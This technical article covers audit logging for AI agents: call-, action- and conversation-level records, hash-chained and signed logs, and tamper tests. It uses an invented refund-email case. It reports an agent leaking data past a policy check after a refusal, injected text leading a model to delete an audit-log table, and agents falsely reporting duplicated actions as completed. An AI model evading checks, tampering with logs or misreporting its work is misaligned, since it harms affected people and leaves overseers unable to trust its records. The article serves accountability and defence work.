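# Audit Records for AI Agents: Logging by Call, by Action or by Conversation, and Who Is Held to Account

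## What an agent's audit record is for and what it can count

An audit record for an AI agent is evidence the operator keeps so that someone can later work out what the agent did, whether it followed the rules, and who is accountable for the result. An agent here means a language model with software that lets it act outside the conversation, such as by querying a database, sending an email or making a payment. Its mistakes can affect people who never used it, and when one of them complains, the operator needs more reliable evidence than the agent's own account.

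Anyone who builds such a record has to decide whether each entry covers a single technical request, a single consequential act, or a whole conversation. The audit unit is what one entry covers. The choice matters because each unit leaves out different information, and nobody can later recover what the software discarded.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot send an email. Engineers wrap it in code called a harness, which assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps its history and memory. A tool is any program the model can call through the harness. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data software emits about its own running. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives typical cases: a model uses a database tool to look up a customer's purchase history, or makes several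 calls to other programs to email a colleague or complete a payment.

The agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of tools and the history so far. The model returns either a reply for the user or a request to use a tool, with the details filled in (recipient, subject, text). The harness runs the tool unless a check installed by the operator blocks the request. It then adds the result to the history and sends everything to the model again, repeating the process until the model returns a final reply.

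In the usual design, the model retains nothing between requests. Its memory is text that the harness saved and put back into the input. The model's output at each step therefore depends on the exact text it received at that step, and an auditor may want to see that text. The harness is also the natural place to write the record, since every request and result passes through it. But it can record only what reaches it. If a mail service accepts a message and the confirmation is lost on the way back, the harness's data won't show that the message went out.

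### A constructed example: the refund email

In an invented case, a user at a company asks an agent to email a customer about a late refund and to include nothing from other accounts. The agent then makes seven tool calls.

| Tool call | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Database query | Returns the customer's refund, which is late |
| 2. Database query | Returns the payment batch that held the refund up, including another customer's disputed order |
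| 3. Send email | An automatic policy check refuses the send, because the draft names the other customer |
| 4. Database query | Returns the new payment date |
| 5. Approval request | A person reads the new draft, and nothing else, and approves it |
| 6. Send email | No confirmation arrives within the time limit, so the harness logs a time-out |
| 7. Send email | Succeeds |

The agent reports that it has sent the email, but the attempt that timed out had also gone through, so the customer gets two copies. The text is also wrong. The first draft named a dental practice whose disputed $2,400 order had held up the batch. The new draft drops the name but still gives "a disputed $2,400 order for dental equipment" as the cause. The policy check searches for names and account numbers, so the new draft passes. The approver never saw the first draft, the refusal or the query results, and could easily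 have taken the order for the customer's own.

### Calls, actions and conversations

A call is one request through a technical interface to a model or a tool, together with its response. OpenTelemetry uses separate operation names for a chat request to a model, the execution of a tool and the invocation of a whole agent. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a model call as a client's call that either generates a response or requests a tool call. If the model in the refund example requests one tool at a time, the task takes eight model calls, seven that request a tool and one that produces the closing message. The seven tool calls bring the total to fifteen calls.

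An action is one act with an outside effect that someone may have to answer for, including its attempts, refusals and approvals. The refund example has one action, the email to the customer, with three attempts, one refusal, one approval and two deliveries. Deciding what counts as one action takes judgement, and someone could fairly argue that the duplicate is a separate action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer division. Its "policy-relevant actions" include tool invocations, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers from one agent to another, so all seven tool calls would count. Both definitions leave out the model's internal states.

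A conversation is everything said and done from an opening request until the matter is closed. Its recorded boundary is technically called a "session". OpenTelemetry's conventions include an identifier for a conversation, described as "session, thread". Software should attach this identifier to its entries when one is available. Under these conventions, a conversation is a label on calls and has no record of its own.

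The refund example can be counted as fifteen calls, one action or one conversation, but the action and the conversation contain different information. The user's instruction to include nothing from other accounts is part of the conversation, and a log of tool calls has no obvious place for it. A log of model calls will contain it only if the operator saves the message text, which is an opt-in setting in OpenTelemetry, with a warning that the text probably includes personal data.

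Calls mostly nest within actions, and actions within conversations. But one database query can supply data for two emails, and a payment that the agent schedules on Monday may go out on Friday, after the session has ended.

### The same choice in older systems

Administrators of ordinary computer systems faced this decision well before language models. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, lists event logging and session audit as separate controls.

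NIST's event logging control (AU-2) requires an organisation to choose which types of event to log, such as failed logons, password changes or the parameters of database queries, and to explain why those types are enough to investigate incidents afterwards. NIST notes that systems can generate records at various levels, down to the individual network packet, and that choosing the right level can help identify root causes. Another control (AU-3) lists six things each record must establish: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the people or things involved.

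Session audit (AU-14) is the ability to record, view, hear or log the content of a user's session, which can include keystrokes, websites visited and file transfers. NIST wants it in addition to event logging, but expects organisations to use it only in defined situations, such as when they suspect a particular person, and to consult lawyers and privacy officials. NIST limits its use partly because session capture can slow systems down and may need special technology. The privacy concerns apply fully to agents, but these technical concerns don't apply well, because the harness already holds the text of the session to feed it back to the model.

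Oracle's databases once offered the choice as a setting. The 2002 manual for Oracle9i describes auditing "by access", which wrote a record each time an audited operation ran. It also describes auditing "by session", which wrote one record per user and database object for each session, from connecting to disconnecting. In Oracle's example, eight SELECT statements (requests to read data) spread over two sessions produce eight records by access and two by session. Most options audited by session by default.

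Oracle's "by session" setting merged repeated actions, so an administrator could learn that a user had read a table during the session but not how many times. NIST's session audit captures what happened within the session. The two are near opposite extremes of detail, so Oracle's setting shouldn't be read as an early version of NIST's control. A claim that a product "audits by session" therefore means little without a description of what the session record contains.

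Oracle's merging also depended on where the log was stored. The database could write to an operating-system file but could not read it back to check for an existing entry, so it might write several records anyway, as Oracle warned users of release 10g. Release 11g stopped merging records. According to *AUDIT*, Oracle's reference page for that release, both settings now write one record for each audited statement and operation, though some values in the records still differ.

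NIST has begun adapting its catalogue of controls to agents and plans separate sets for single agents and for several agents working together. In October 2026 the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had an annotated outline for predictive AI but no finished set for agents, so for now operators have to choose the unit of logging themselves.

### What the record is for

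Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the ability to decide whether conduct complied with the rules and who must answer for it. A system has auditability if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from that evidence. When the dental practice complains and a compliance officer pulls up the logs, she is auditing. Whether she can reconstruct what happened depends on the system's auditability, which somebody determined months earlier by deciding what the harness would save.

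*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses a broader sense of accountability, which includes a body that can question the people involved and the possibility of consequences for them. On that view, even a flawless log provides no accountability if no one has the standing to act on it. This seems right as a description of institutions, but the narrower sense is more useful for comparing records because an auditor can check whether it is met from the record alone.

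Developers already collect detailed data about their agents in debugging traces. A trace shows the steps of a run as timed entries, which OpenTelemetry calls spans, with explicit links between them. An audit record may contain much the same data, but it needs different guarantees.

A company may keep only a sample of its traces. OpenTelemetry advises developers that if the large majority of requests succeed without delay, "you do not need 100% of your traces". A sample is enough for finding a slow server, but if the company with the refund agent keeps a random tenth of its traces, there is a 90% chance that it has no trace for the email in dispute. Data can also be lost on the way to storage. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.4.0* requires the sending program to drop data after certain errors, and recommends that it count what it dropped. By contrast, *Audit Logging*, from the European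 cloud-software project ApeiroRA, says that audit logs are usually subject to long retention and that providers must guarantee completeness. ApeiroRA wants to bring audit logging into OpenTelemetry, so one pipeline may end up carrying both traces and audit logs.

Traces also serve different readers from audit records. Ojewale and colleagues observe that tools for tracking model development serve developers' needs and often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. In their invented case of a bank's mortgage chatbot, investigators have to search experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose recording approvals and waivers as separate entries. Their design covers a model's life from training through deployment and monitoring, but largely leaves out an agent's individual runs. The approval in the refund example also needs its own entry, because a trace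 that marks call 5 as "succeeded" leaves out who gave the approval and what that person saw.

### A verdict with five slots

Comparing audit units requires a fixed idea of what an auditor is trying to produce. Nian and colleagues argue that a defensible audit ends in a verdict of the form V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and that each component needs its own kind of evidence.

| Slot | Auditor's question | In the refund example |
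|---|---|---|
| s, the action | What happened? | The email, with its recipient and full text |
| c, the context | In what circumstances? | The refusal, the redraft, the approval and the time-out |
| ν, compliance | Did it comply with a stated rule? | Comply or violate, for one rule at a time |
| r, the responsible party | Which component or chain of components was responsible? | User, agent, email tool and mail service, with the approver in between |
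| σ, the integrity of the evidence | Can anyone trust the record? | Whatever protects the log against later changes |

For the action, it matters both whether an entry exists and whether it has enough detail. Nian and colleagues measure these separately as coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity, the average share of needed fields that survive for the actions that do appear. If the company logs only the name of each tool, all seven calls appear and coverage is 100%. But if reconstructing a call takes five fields (tool, arguments, result, time and caller), fidelity is 20%, and no one can tell from the record what the email contained.

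Nian and colleagues find existing tools especially weak on context. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and the agent then changes the content and gets a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell a clean run from a retry that got round the policy. The refund example follows the same pattern. They leave a further difficulty unresolved. If the log contains no refusal, an auditor can't tell whether none occurred or nobody recorded it, unless the system marks the start and end of each phase.

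Responsibility for a step often runs through a chain of parties, from whatever carried it out back to the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. Logs tend to record only the parties closest to the step. When one agent hands a task to another, the log may show the second agent's request but nothing about the first agent.

The other four slots depend on integrity, because a record proves little if someone could have edited it without being noticed. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none; append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries; hash-chained, where each entry contains a digest of the previous one; and signed, which lets an outsider verify the record without relying on the original system.

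Nian and colleagues define auditability by minimum scores on these measures but don't say how high the minimums should be, and they have not yet fully audited any deployed system. Their case for exactly five slots is informal. The slots still make a good checklist, because each is included for a stated reason and it is easy to see which ones a record leaves empty.

### Why one missing field can defeat a large log

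Checking a rule for compliance can give three results: "comply", "violate", or undecidable from the record. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if even one field needed to check it is missing from the record of every step that bears on the rule, however many events the log contains.

Suppose the company's rule is that no email may go out unless a person has already approved that exact text. To check this, the auditor needs the time of the approval, the time of the send, and the approved and sent texts or a digest of each. The log has everything except the approved text. She can see that someone approved something at 10:04 and that an email went out at 10:06, but she can't tell whether it was the same message. Adding a field for the approved text to the approval entry would fix this, while logging more events with the same fields would not. A log could meet all six of NIST's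 basic content requirements and still lack that field, though NIST does let organisations specify additional fields.

Nian and colleagues call a rule decidable if it comes out as "comply" or "violate", and they state that a rule is undecidable if the record lacks even one needed field. The proof takes a few lines, and they say the result isn't deep. The requirement is a little too strict, because if a provably complete log shows an email with no approval of any kind, the rule was broken, and the missing text makes no difference.

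An auditor may also be unable to get an answer when every field appears somewhere in the log. Suppose a second rule is that one approval covers one delivery. The log has a delivery field, which is filled in for call 7, but call 6 has only a time-out. The proposition doesn't apply, since the field is present for one of the two sends, but the auditor still needs the mail service's records to decide whether the agent broke the rule.

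All of this concerns what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which are rules a machine can check from recorded fields. The researchers leave open how to handle rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. The user's instruction in the refund example is also a rule about meaning. The email complied with the approval rule, since the text sent was the text the person approved, but somebody has to read it to find out that it broke the user's instruction. If the company had saved only digests of the two texts, an auditor could confirm that they matched but couldn't see that the email mentioned the dental order.

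## One record per call

Calls are the easiest unit to log because software can detect exactly where each one begins and ends. A call starts when the harness sends a request and ends when a response arrives or the time limit passes. The logging code doesn't need to interpret the content, so one small program can log calls to every tool an agent has.

If an operator logs every call, nobody has to decide in advance which steps matter. In the refund example, call 2 was a routine look-up of a payment batch that few operators would have thought worth recording, but it was how the other customer's order reached the agent. An operator who logs only the steps that look important may have no record of that query.

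The harness or a separate program writes the record, without the agent's involvement. The refund agent reported sending one email, but its call log contains two send requests with the same text, enough for an auditor to suspect a duplicate.

### How software intercepts a call

The most useful place to log a tool call is between the model's request and the tool, because software there can also stop the call. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an open-source program that does this in five steps:

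1. AEGIS patches the libraries through which the agent talks to the model. The developer adds two lines of code.
2. When the model's response contains a tool request, the patched library takes out the tool's name and arguments, sends them to a separate gateway program and pauses the agent.
3. The gateway extracts all the text in the arguments, including text buried in nested structures, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks or leaks of personal data. It then checks the operator's own policies.
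4. The gateway answers "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call waits up to five minutes for a person to decide.
5. AEGIS logs the decision, and the tool runs only if the call has permission.

The check happens before the tool runs, so the log includes refused calls. In the refund example, the mail service's own log would not include call 3, because that request never left the company.

Engineers can also intercept calls elsewhere, and the location determines which fields they can record. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) compares four locations in Oathpost, a system Shaw built. A wrapper inside the agent's own program receives every argument but not the network destination. A gateway in front of a tool server receives the tool's name and arguments but takes the caller's identity from its own settings. A proxy on the network receives the destination and body of each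 web request but no description of the tool. A hook in a coding agent receives whatever the coding agent reports. Two companies that both claim to log every call could therefore hold quite different evidence.

### Two formats for the record

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed for auditors. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is Sharif's individual proposal, and the task force has not adopted it.

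Every record in Sharif's format has twelve required fields, including the time, the agent's identifier and version, a session identifier, the type of step, its outcome and a digest of the previous record. The outcome must be "success", "failure", "timeout", "denied" or "escalated". A tool call's record also has the tool's name and a digest of its parameters. The tool's response gets a separate record, which points back to the call.

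One required field shows whether the logger wrote the record before, during or after the step. Sharif added it in August 2026 because a log written entirely afterwards can't prove that any check took place beforehand. Under the revised draft, the logger must write the record of a refusal before the action could have run. In high-risk systems, any action that changes the outside world needs one record before it and another after.

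Sharif's worked example is a £500 payment with six records: the start of the session, a sanctions check, the response to that check, a decision to approve the payment, the payment call and the end of the session. The payment record contains the approval record's identifier, so an auditor can trace the payment to its approval. But the log doesn't show the payee or the person who wanted the payment made. The payment's details are stored as a digest because the draft forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in audit records.

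OpenTelemetry's conventions, by contrast, serve developers first. Their optional fields include the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processed and the reason it stopped. The table compares what each format offers for a call such as the final email.

| | Sharif's draft | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Type of step | "tool_call" | "execute_tool" |
| Identity of the software | Agent identifier and version, required | Agent identifier, name and version, where available |
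| Link to other calls | Session identifier and previous record, required | Trace identifier, plus a conversation identifier where available |
| Message text | Digest only | Full text, if the operator opts in |
| Failure | One of the five outcomes | An error type |
| Protection against editing | Hash chain, with optional signatures | None |

Earlier versions of OpenTelemetry produced a separate event for each message. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that long conversations generated a flood of events that were "painful to query and correlate", so the project moved the message content onto the call's span or into a single event. OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing, and in August 2026 they still had "Development" status, according to TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure.

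### Hash chains and signatures

An agent can edit its own log unless the operator keeps the log out of its reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. In the opening example of the AEGIS paper, text an attacker planted leads a model to request a database command that deletes a table called "audit_log". The basic defence is to let only the harness or gateway write to the log. A hash chain then makes later changes detectable.

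Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula that Oathpost uses:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ JCS(eᵢ))

Here eᵢ is the i-th record and hᵢ is the digest stored with it. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit digest, and even a one-letter change gives a different result. JCS writes out a record in a fixed way, so the same content always produces the same bytes. The symbol ‖ joins two pieces end to end, and the chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Sharif's version stores the digest of the whole previous record in the next one, which has much the same effect.

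Suppose the refund agent's log has seven records, and an employee changes record 3 from "refused" to "allowed". The edited record no longer matches h₃. If the employee recomputes h₃, record 4 fails the check, because the logger computed h₄ from the old h₃. Recomputing h₄ makes record 5 fail, and so on, so the employee has to recompute all five digests from h₃ to h₇ to hide the edit.

A computer can do that almost instantly, so a chain alone doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole file. An outsider who holds a copy of the original h₇ can detect the rewrite, because the new chain will end in a different value.

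Signatures are another defence against forgery. In Sharif's format, the signer computes a digest of the record, signs it with a private key and adds the signature to the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But an employee who can use the private key can also sign forged records. Sharif recommends that, once an outside authority has verified an agent's identity, a component independent of the agent write the records and sign them with its own key.

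The operator may still control that component. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such a log to a logbook written by a flight crew, which can be honest and careful but still requires readers to trust the crew. It proposes adding evidence of which software wrote the log, supplied by a hardware component that the manufacturer endorses.

A chain's protection also depends on which fields go into the digest. The code published with AEGIS computes the digest from the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous digest, with no separate field for the decision or the tool's result. If the deployed program does the same, someone could change "block" to "allow" in the log and the chain would still verify.

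### Missing records at the end of a chain

A hash chain alone doesn't reveal whether records have been deleted from its end. If someone deletes records 6 and 7 from the refund log, the remaining five still verify, and the log no longer contains a record of a successful email. Sharif's format ends a session with a closing record that can include a count of the records. But a crash can also leave a session without a closing record, so its absence doesn't prove tampering.

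*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this weakness by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but not at the last event, because no later event held its digest. Sealing events in batches of 100 revealed tampering there too. An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. The researchers detected this only when they also published the batch digests on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events.

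Records can also disappear without tampering. Shaw set up a database to confirm each record before saving it to disk, then crashed it in five runs. The records of seven decisions that the agent's software had already received were lost, yet every chain still passed verification.

Oathpost normally saves the record before it releases the decision. Shaw tested this design with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full disks, over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and found no released decision missing from the log. But because the record is saved first, the log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the requesting software and 4,548 that arrived after its two-second deadline, so a recorded permission doesn't prove that the call ran.

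### What logging every call costs

Yuan and colleagues measured the delay that AEGIS adds to each call, using 1,000 consecutive calls on a local deployment. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99% of calls it was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. They put a typical model response at between one and thirty seconds, so a user is unlikely to notice the delay. A gateway in a distant data centre would add network time.

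The researchers also tested the checks on 48 attacks they had assembled from documented techniques, and AEGIS blocked them all. On 500 harmless calls it raised six false alarms (1.2%), all on legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition. The attack result is weaker evidence than the delay measurement, because the researchers chose attacks of known kinds and acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants. But a harmful call that gets past the filter still leaves a record, so a call log doesn't depend on the filter's accuracy.

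Writing the record is only a small part of that delay. In 30 runs of 10,000 synthetic events on one machine, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that the Agent Flight Recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes. Plain logging in the same test took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection and extra fields added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The researchers also replayed 38 events from real coding tasks, and the overhead was again in microseconds. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts its checks in the operating system's core, reports 0.73 microseconds for a hash-chained entry.

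Saving each record safely before the call proceeds takes far more time, about 45% of Oathpost's server time per decision at low load. One customer's chain could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of them within half a second. The chain limits the speed because each new record has to wait for the one before it. Shaw's figures come from a single laptop, but a limit like this would matter for a company running hundreds of busy agents on one chain, though hardly for an agent that sends refund emails.

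### What a call log can miss

A log can record every call and still omit the argument that caused the damage. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of an agent that manages applications on a company's servers. Its "scale" tool changes how many copies of an application are running. Scaling to five is routine, while scaling to zero shuts the application down. A log with only the tool's name can't distinguish the two. Sharif's digests also hide the argument unless the operator saves the original elsewhere, as the draft allows.

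Some effects never pass through the logger. AEGIS can't catch requests that bypass its patched libraries, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't promise that every event reaches their recorder. In the design analysis in *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), five of 15 routes by which an agent can act escape every checkpoint above the operating system's core. Even a call on the expected route can go unrecorded. Shaw found that one of Oathpost's four interception points never sent calls with certain unusual values to the policy check, so those calls left no decision record.

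Call records also contain little about authority and purpose. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a company commentary on OpenTelemetry's conventions, notes that the agent's identifier, name and version establish which software ran. An auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent to act and under what limits. Sharif's format has a field for the policy behind a decision and another for a person who overrides the agent, but none for the principal on whose behalf the agent acts.

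Designers can add some of this. An event in the Agent Flight Recorder has fields for policy checks, human approval and the agent that delegated the task. Its "intent" field contains only the tool and arguments that the model proposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and may contain private information. An auditor can therefore learn that the refund agent proposed to query the payment batch, but not why.

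### The refund email in seven records

A reader can use the seven tool-call records to answer different questions, depending on what the company saved. The table compares full arguments and results with digests of the kind Sharif proposes, on the assumption that nothing bypassed the log.

| Auditor's question | Full arguments and results | Digests only |
|---|---|---|
| Did the policy check refuse a draft? | Yes, and she can read the draft | Yes, but she can't read the draft |
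| Where did the dental order come from? | From the result of call 2 | Undecided |
| Did a person approve the text that went out? | Yes, the texts match | Undecided |
| Did calls 6 and 7 request the same email? | Yes | Yes, if every argument was identical |
| Did call 6 deliver a copy? | Undecided | Undecided |
| Did the email break the user's instruction? | Undecided | Undecided |

If the log records the full content of each call, it is strong evidence about the leak. The auditor can search for "$2,400" and find it in the result of call 2, the refused draft, the approval request and both send requests. She can also confirm from the approval request that the approver saw only the new draft.

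Digests lose most of this. They can't even show that the person approved the text that was sent, because Sharif's draft computes one digest over all of a call's parameters. The send request includes a recipient and a subject line, which the approval request in this example doesn't, so their digests differ even though the email text is the same. A separate digest of the text alone would solve this problem.

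Neither version is enough to answer the last two questions. To confirm delivery, the company needs the mail service's log or signed receipt, and no tool call contains the user's instruction.

The company could capture the instruction by logging the full text of the eight model calls. Each call repeats the history so far, so the log can contain the whole conversation many times over. It is also much larger and more sensitive than the log that Bindschaedler and colleagues found to have low overhead. In a test reported in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), logs of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of planted faults, while records that also covered changes to the agent's context and memory revealed 98.3%.

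### Grouping calls afterwards

The best argument for starting with one record per call is that an auditor can group the calls later. She can put calls 3, 5, 6 and 7 together as "the email to the customer" and add the three queries as background. If the company had saved only a summary of the email, nobody could recover the separate calls from it. The argument holds as long as the records contain the links between related calls.

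Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much structured records help by planting an attack in a synthetic log and searching for the relevant policy check. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on a dedicated field returned just that one. The gap would probably be smaller in a real investigation, because they wrote both the incident and the queries, and compared their system with plain logs rather than a mature product.

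Calls are hard to group when different programs label them differently. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, an issue in the tracker for the open-source website system Drupal, describes how Drupal's AI software marked related calls with informal prefixes inside tags. Every dashboard or debugging tool needed its own way to interpret the prefixes, and the developers then introduced a new one that no existing tool could read. The issue proposes using OpenTelemetry's standard conversation identifier instead.

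A standard identifier helps only if programs fill it in, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* lets applications that manage their own history leave it out. Field names can also change between versions. Greptime notes that release 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry advises existing software to keep producing its old format by default, so a company that follows this advice everywhere could still have two names for the same field in its logs.

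Even a correct session identifier may not cover a whole task. In Sharif's format, an agent that splits its work into parallel paths must give each path its own session identifier. An auditor who searches for the original session then has to follow the delegation records to find the rest of the task.

Joining logs from different organisations is harder still. Suppose the mail service assigns each message an identifier and returns it with the confirmation. The company has the identifier for call 7 but not for call 6, because that confirmation never arrived. The mail service's log lists two messages to the customer, so the auditor can use the identifier to match the second to call 7 and conclude that the other came from call 6. If the agent had sent the same customer several identical emails that morning and three of the calls had timed out, she couldn't tell which of those calls produced which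 message.

The harness can reduce this problem by creating an identifier before the first attempt and sending it with every retry. Oathpost's client library does this when it requests a policy decision, so the server recognises a request it has already recorded. But this covers only retries the library makes itself. In the refund example, the model requested call 7 as a new call after the time-out, so software that assigns one identifier per call would give it a new identifier. Calls 6 and 7 would share an identifier only if someone told the harness that both were attempts to send the same email.

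## One record per action

In the refund example, an action record links calls 6 and 7 from the start. The harness opens one record for the email, gives it an identifier, and files every attempt, refusal, approval and delivery under it.

The best reason to keep one record per action is that people are held to account for actions. The dental practice will complain that somebody disclosed its order, and the customer may complain about getting the same email twice, but nobody complains about a network request. Company rules are mostly about actions too, such as a rule that any payment above a limit needs a second signature. To check that rule against a call log, an auditor first has to work out which calls made up each payment, and she may get it wrong. With an action record, the harness has already grouped the calls for her.

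Operators also make promises about actions. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists six claims that operators commonly make, including "Every external action is logged" and "A person approves every external transmission." To check either one, an auditor needs a list of external actions.

The agent's own report is a poor substitute for that list. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) ran agents through 25,930 simulated tasks, most with a planted fault. When an agent duplicated an effect, such as a charge or an email, it still reported the task as completed 90% of the time.

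### How a system decides what counts

Keeping one record per action requires a rule that separates consequential acts from everything else an agent does. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) mainly proposes a way to prove that published results came from a real run, but one section extends the idea to agents and defines such a rule precisely. The rule, called a designation (D), returns 1 for every action the log must account for. The paper's examples are tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of sub-agents, which are agents that handle part of a task. D could also select commitments to other organisations, such as accepting a price.

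For every executed action xₖ with D(xₖ) = 1, the log must contain an entry eₖ that binds together three things:

- the identity of the agent that performed it, αₖ
- its content, (ιₖ, ωₖ), meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- its position in the order of the session

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, later denies or changes any of these, a checking program should reject the log and locate the altered entry. Keita and Homan achieve this with a hash chain. An outside server signs the first record, which contains D, and later signs the final digest, so the operator can't narrow D after an incident without being detected.

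They also require completeness, which means the software must commit an entry for each designated action before that action can take effect. Telling the agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a bug could let it act without logging. Since the entry is written before the action takes effect, the outcome needs a second entry, as in Sharif's format.

If the company's D selects emails to outside addresses, calls 6 and 7 each get an entry. The database queries get none, including the one that fetched the dental order. The refused send in call 3 doesn't need an entry because the definition covers only executed actions, and the policy check stopped that send. A company that wants a record of refusals has to designate attempts as well.

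If D selected every tool call, the action log would become a call log again, so selecting fewer calls requires criteria. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers by type, severity, reversibility and the system's confidence in its findings. Reversible work such as summarising needs no approval. Medium-impact actions need an analyst's countersignature. Actions that are severe, hard to reverse or likely to affect customers need a named person's approval and a recorded justification.

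That system uses the tiers to assign approvals and logs everything regardless of tier, but the same criteria could determine which actions get a full record. An email to a customer would belong in the top tier because nobody can unsend it. One weakness is that the main agent chooses the tier, although the log records the agent's reasons.

### The fields of a complete record

Shah and Kathrotia include most of the fields below in their record for an action. The separate field for effects follows Li, who compared agents' actions with a ledger of what each service had carried out.

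| Field | What it contains | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One per action, shared by all its attempts | Covers calls 3, 5, 6 and 7 |
| Agent and principal | Who acted, and for whom | The refund agent, for the user who asked |
| Identity used | The agent's own account or a person's | The account that sent the email |
| Content | Tool, recipient and other arguments, in full or as digests | Both drafts |
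| Sources | Where the content came from | Calls 1, 2 and 4 |
| Checks | Each check, its result, and whether it used a model | One refusal, then passes |
| Approval | Who approved what, when, and how many times the agent has used it | One approval, two sends |
| Attempts | Time, position in the session and outcome of each | Refused, timed out, succeeded |
| Effects | What the outside service did | Two deliveries |
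| Open obligations | Required steps that nobody has yet taken | Finding out what happened to call 6 |

Zhao notes that AIMS, a draft on agent identity from an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, lists seven minimum audit fields. They include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, so a log could meet that minimum by recording "send email" without the recipient's address.

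Identity needs its own field because an agent can act through its own account or a person's. Microsoft's documentation for Entrabot, an agent that sends Teams messages and works with files, lists three values for this field: "agent" when Entrabot acted under its own user identity, "delegated-human" when it used a person's access token, and "none" when it had no authenticated identity. If an agent sends an email with a person's token, the mail service may list that person as the sender, and the identity field may be the only evidence that software sent it.

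The field is only as reliable as the code that fills it in. Entrabot's logging function enters "agent" and "success" by default. Entrabot also gives the model a logging tool and instructs it to call the tool before acting. If the model does so but leaves the outcome unset, the log will record a success before anything has happened. Entrabot's file operations avoid this by using a wrapper that writes "pending" before each operation and "success" or "failure" after it.

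*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a similar pattern, with separate entries before an action, after it and when it fails. An auditor can pair those entries reliably only if they share an identifier for the attempt, which Yu's sample code doesn't set.

### Refusals, retries and batches

Refusals are simple to record if the system logs decisions. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a log that grows by exactly one entry each time the system approves, rejects or escalates a proposed action. If such a system ruled on each attempt to send the email in the refund example, the log would contain one rejection and two approvals. The three entries would still need a shared identifier to show that they concern the same email.

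Retries are harder because the harness can't determine what happened to a request that timed out. The request may never have arrived, may have succeeded without a reply getting back, or may still be on its way. An action record therefore needs "unknown" as a possible outcome. Entrabot's wrapper writes "failure" whenever an operation raises an error, so it would probably record a time-out like call 6 as a failure, even though the email arrived.

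Li tested agents in this position, using nine models and six simulated services. Six frontier models, told to do everything exactly once, usually checked before they retried. When the first request had already gone through and only the reply was missing, they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in transit, the check often found nothing and the agents sent the request again, producing duplicates in 56% of runs. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicates without a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit.

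The remedy is an idempotency key, which is the same identifier sent with every attempt so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Offering keys on every type of write that needed one cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, because the agents nearly always used them. An action's identifier could also serve as the key, as long as the action's details don't change. Li's simulated billing service, modelled on the payment company Stripe, rejects a repeated key if the details have changed.

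Sometimes the agent has no sign that anything went wrong. When the network delivered one request twice, the agent saw a single success, and 74% of runs produced duplicates. The harness's log would then show one attempt and one success for two charges. The record has to take its count of effects from the service, or it will miss the duplicates as the agent did.

One call can also perform many actions. An email to 200 customers is one request but potentially 200 disclosures. In Li's tests, a request to insert several database rows could time out with only half of them written. A single outcome field can't record which rows were written, so each row needs its own result. The agent can then resend only the missing rows.

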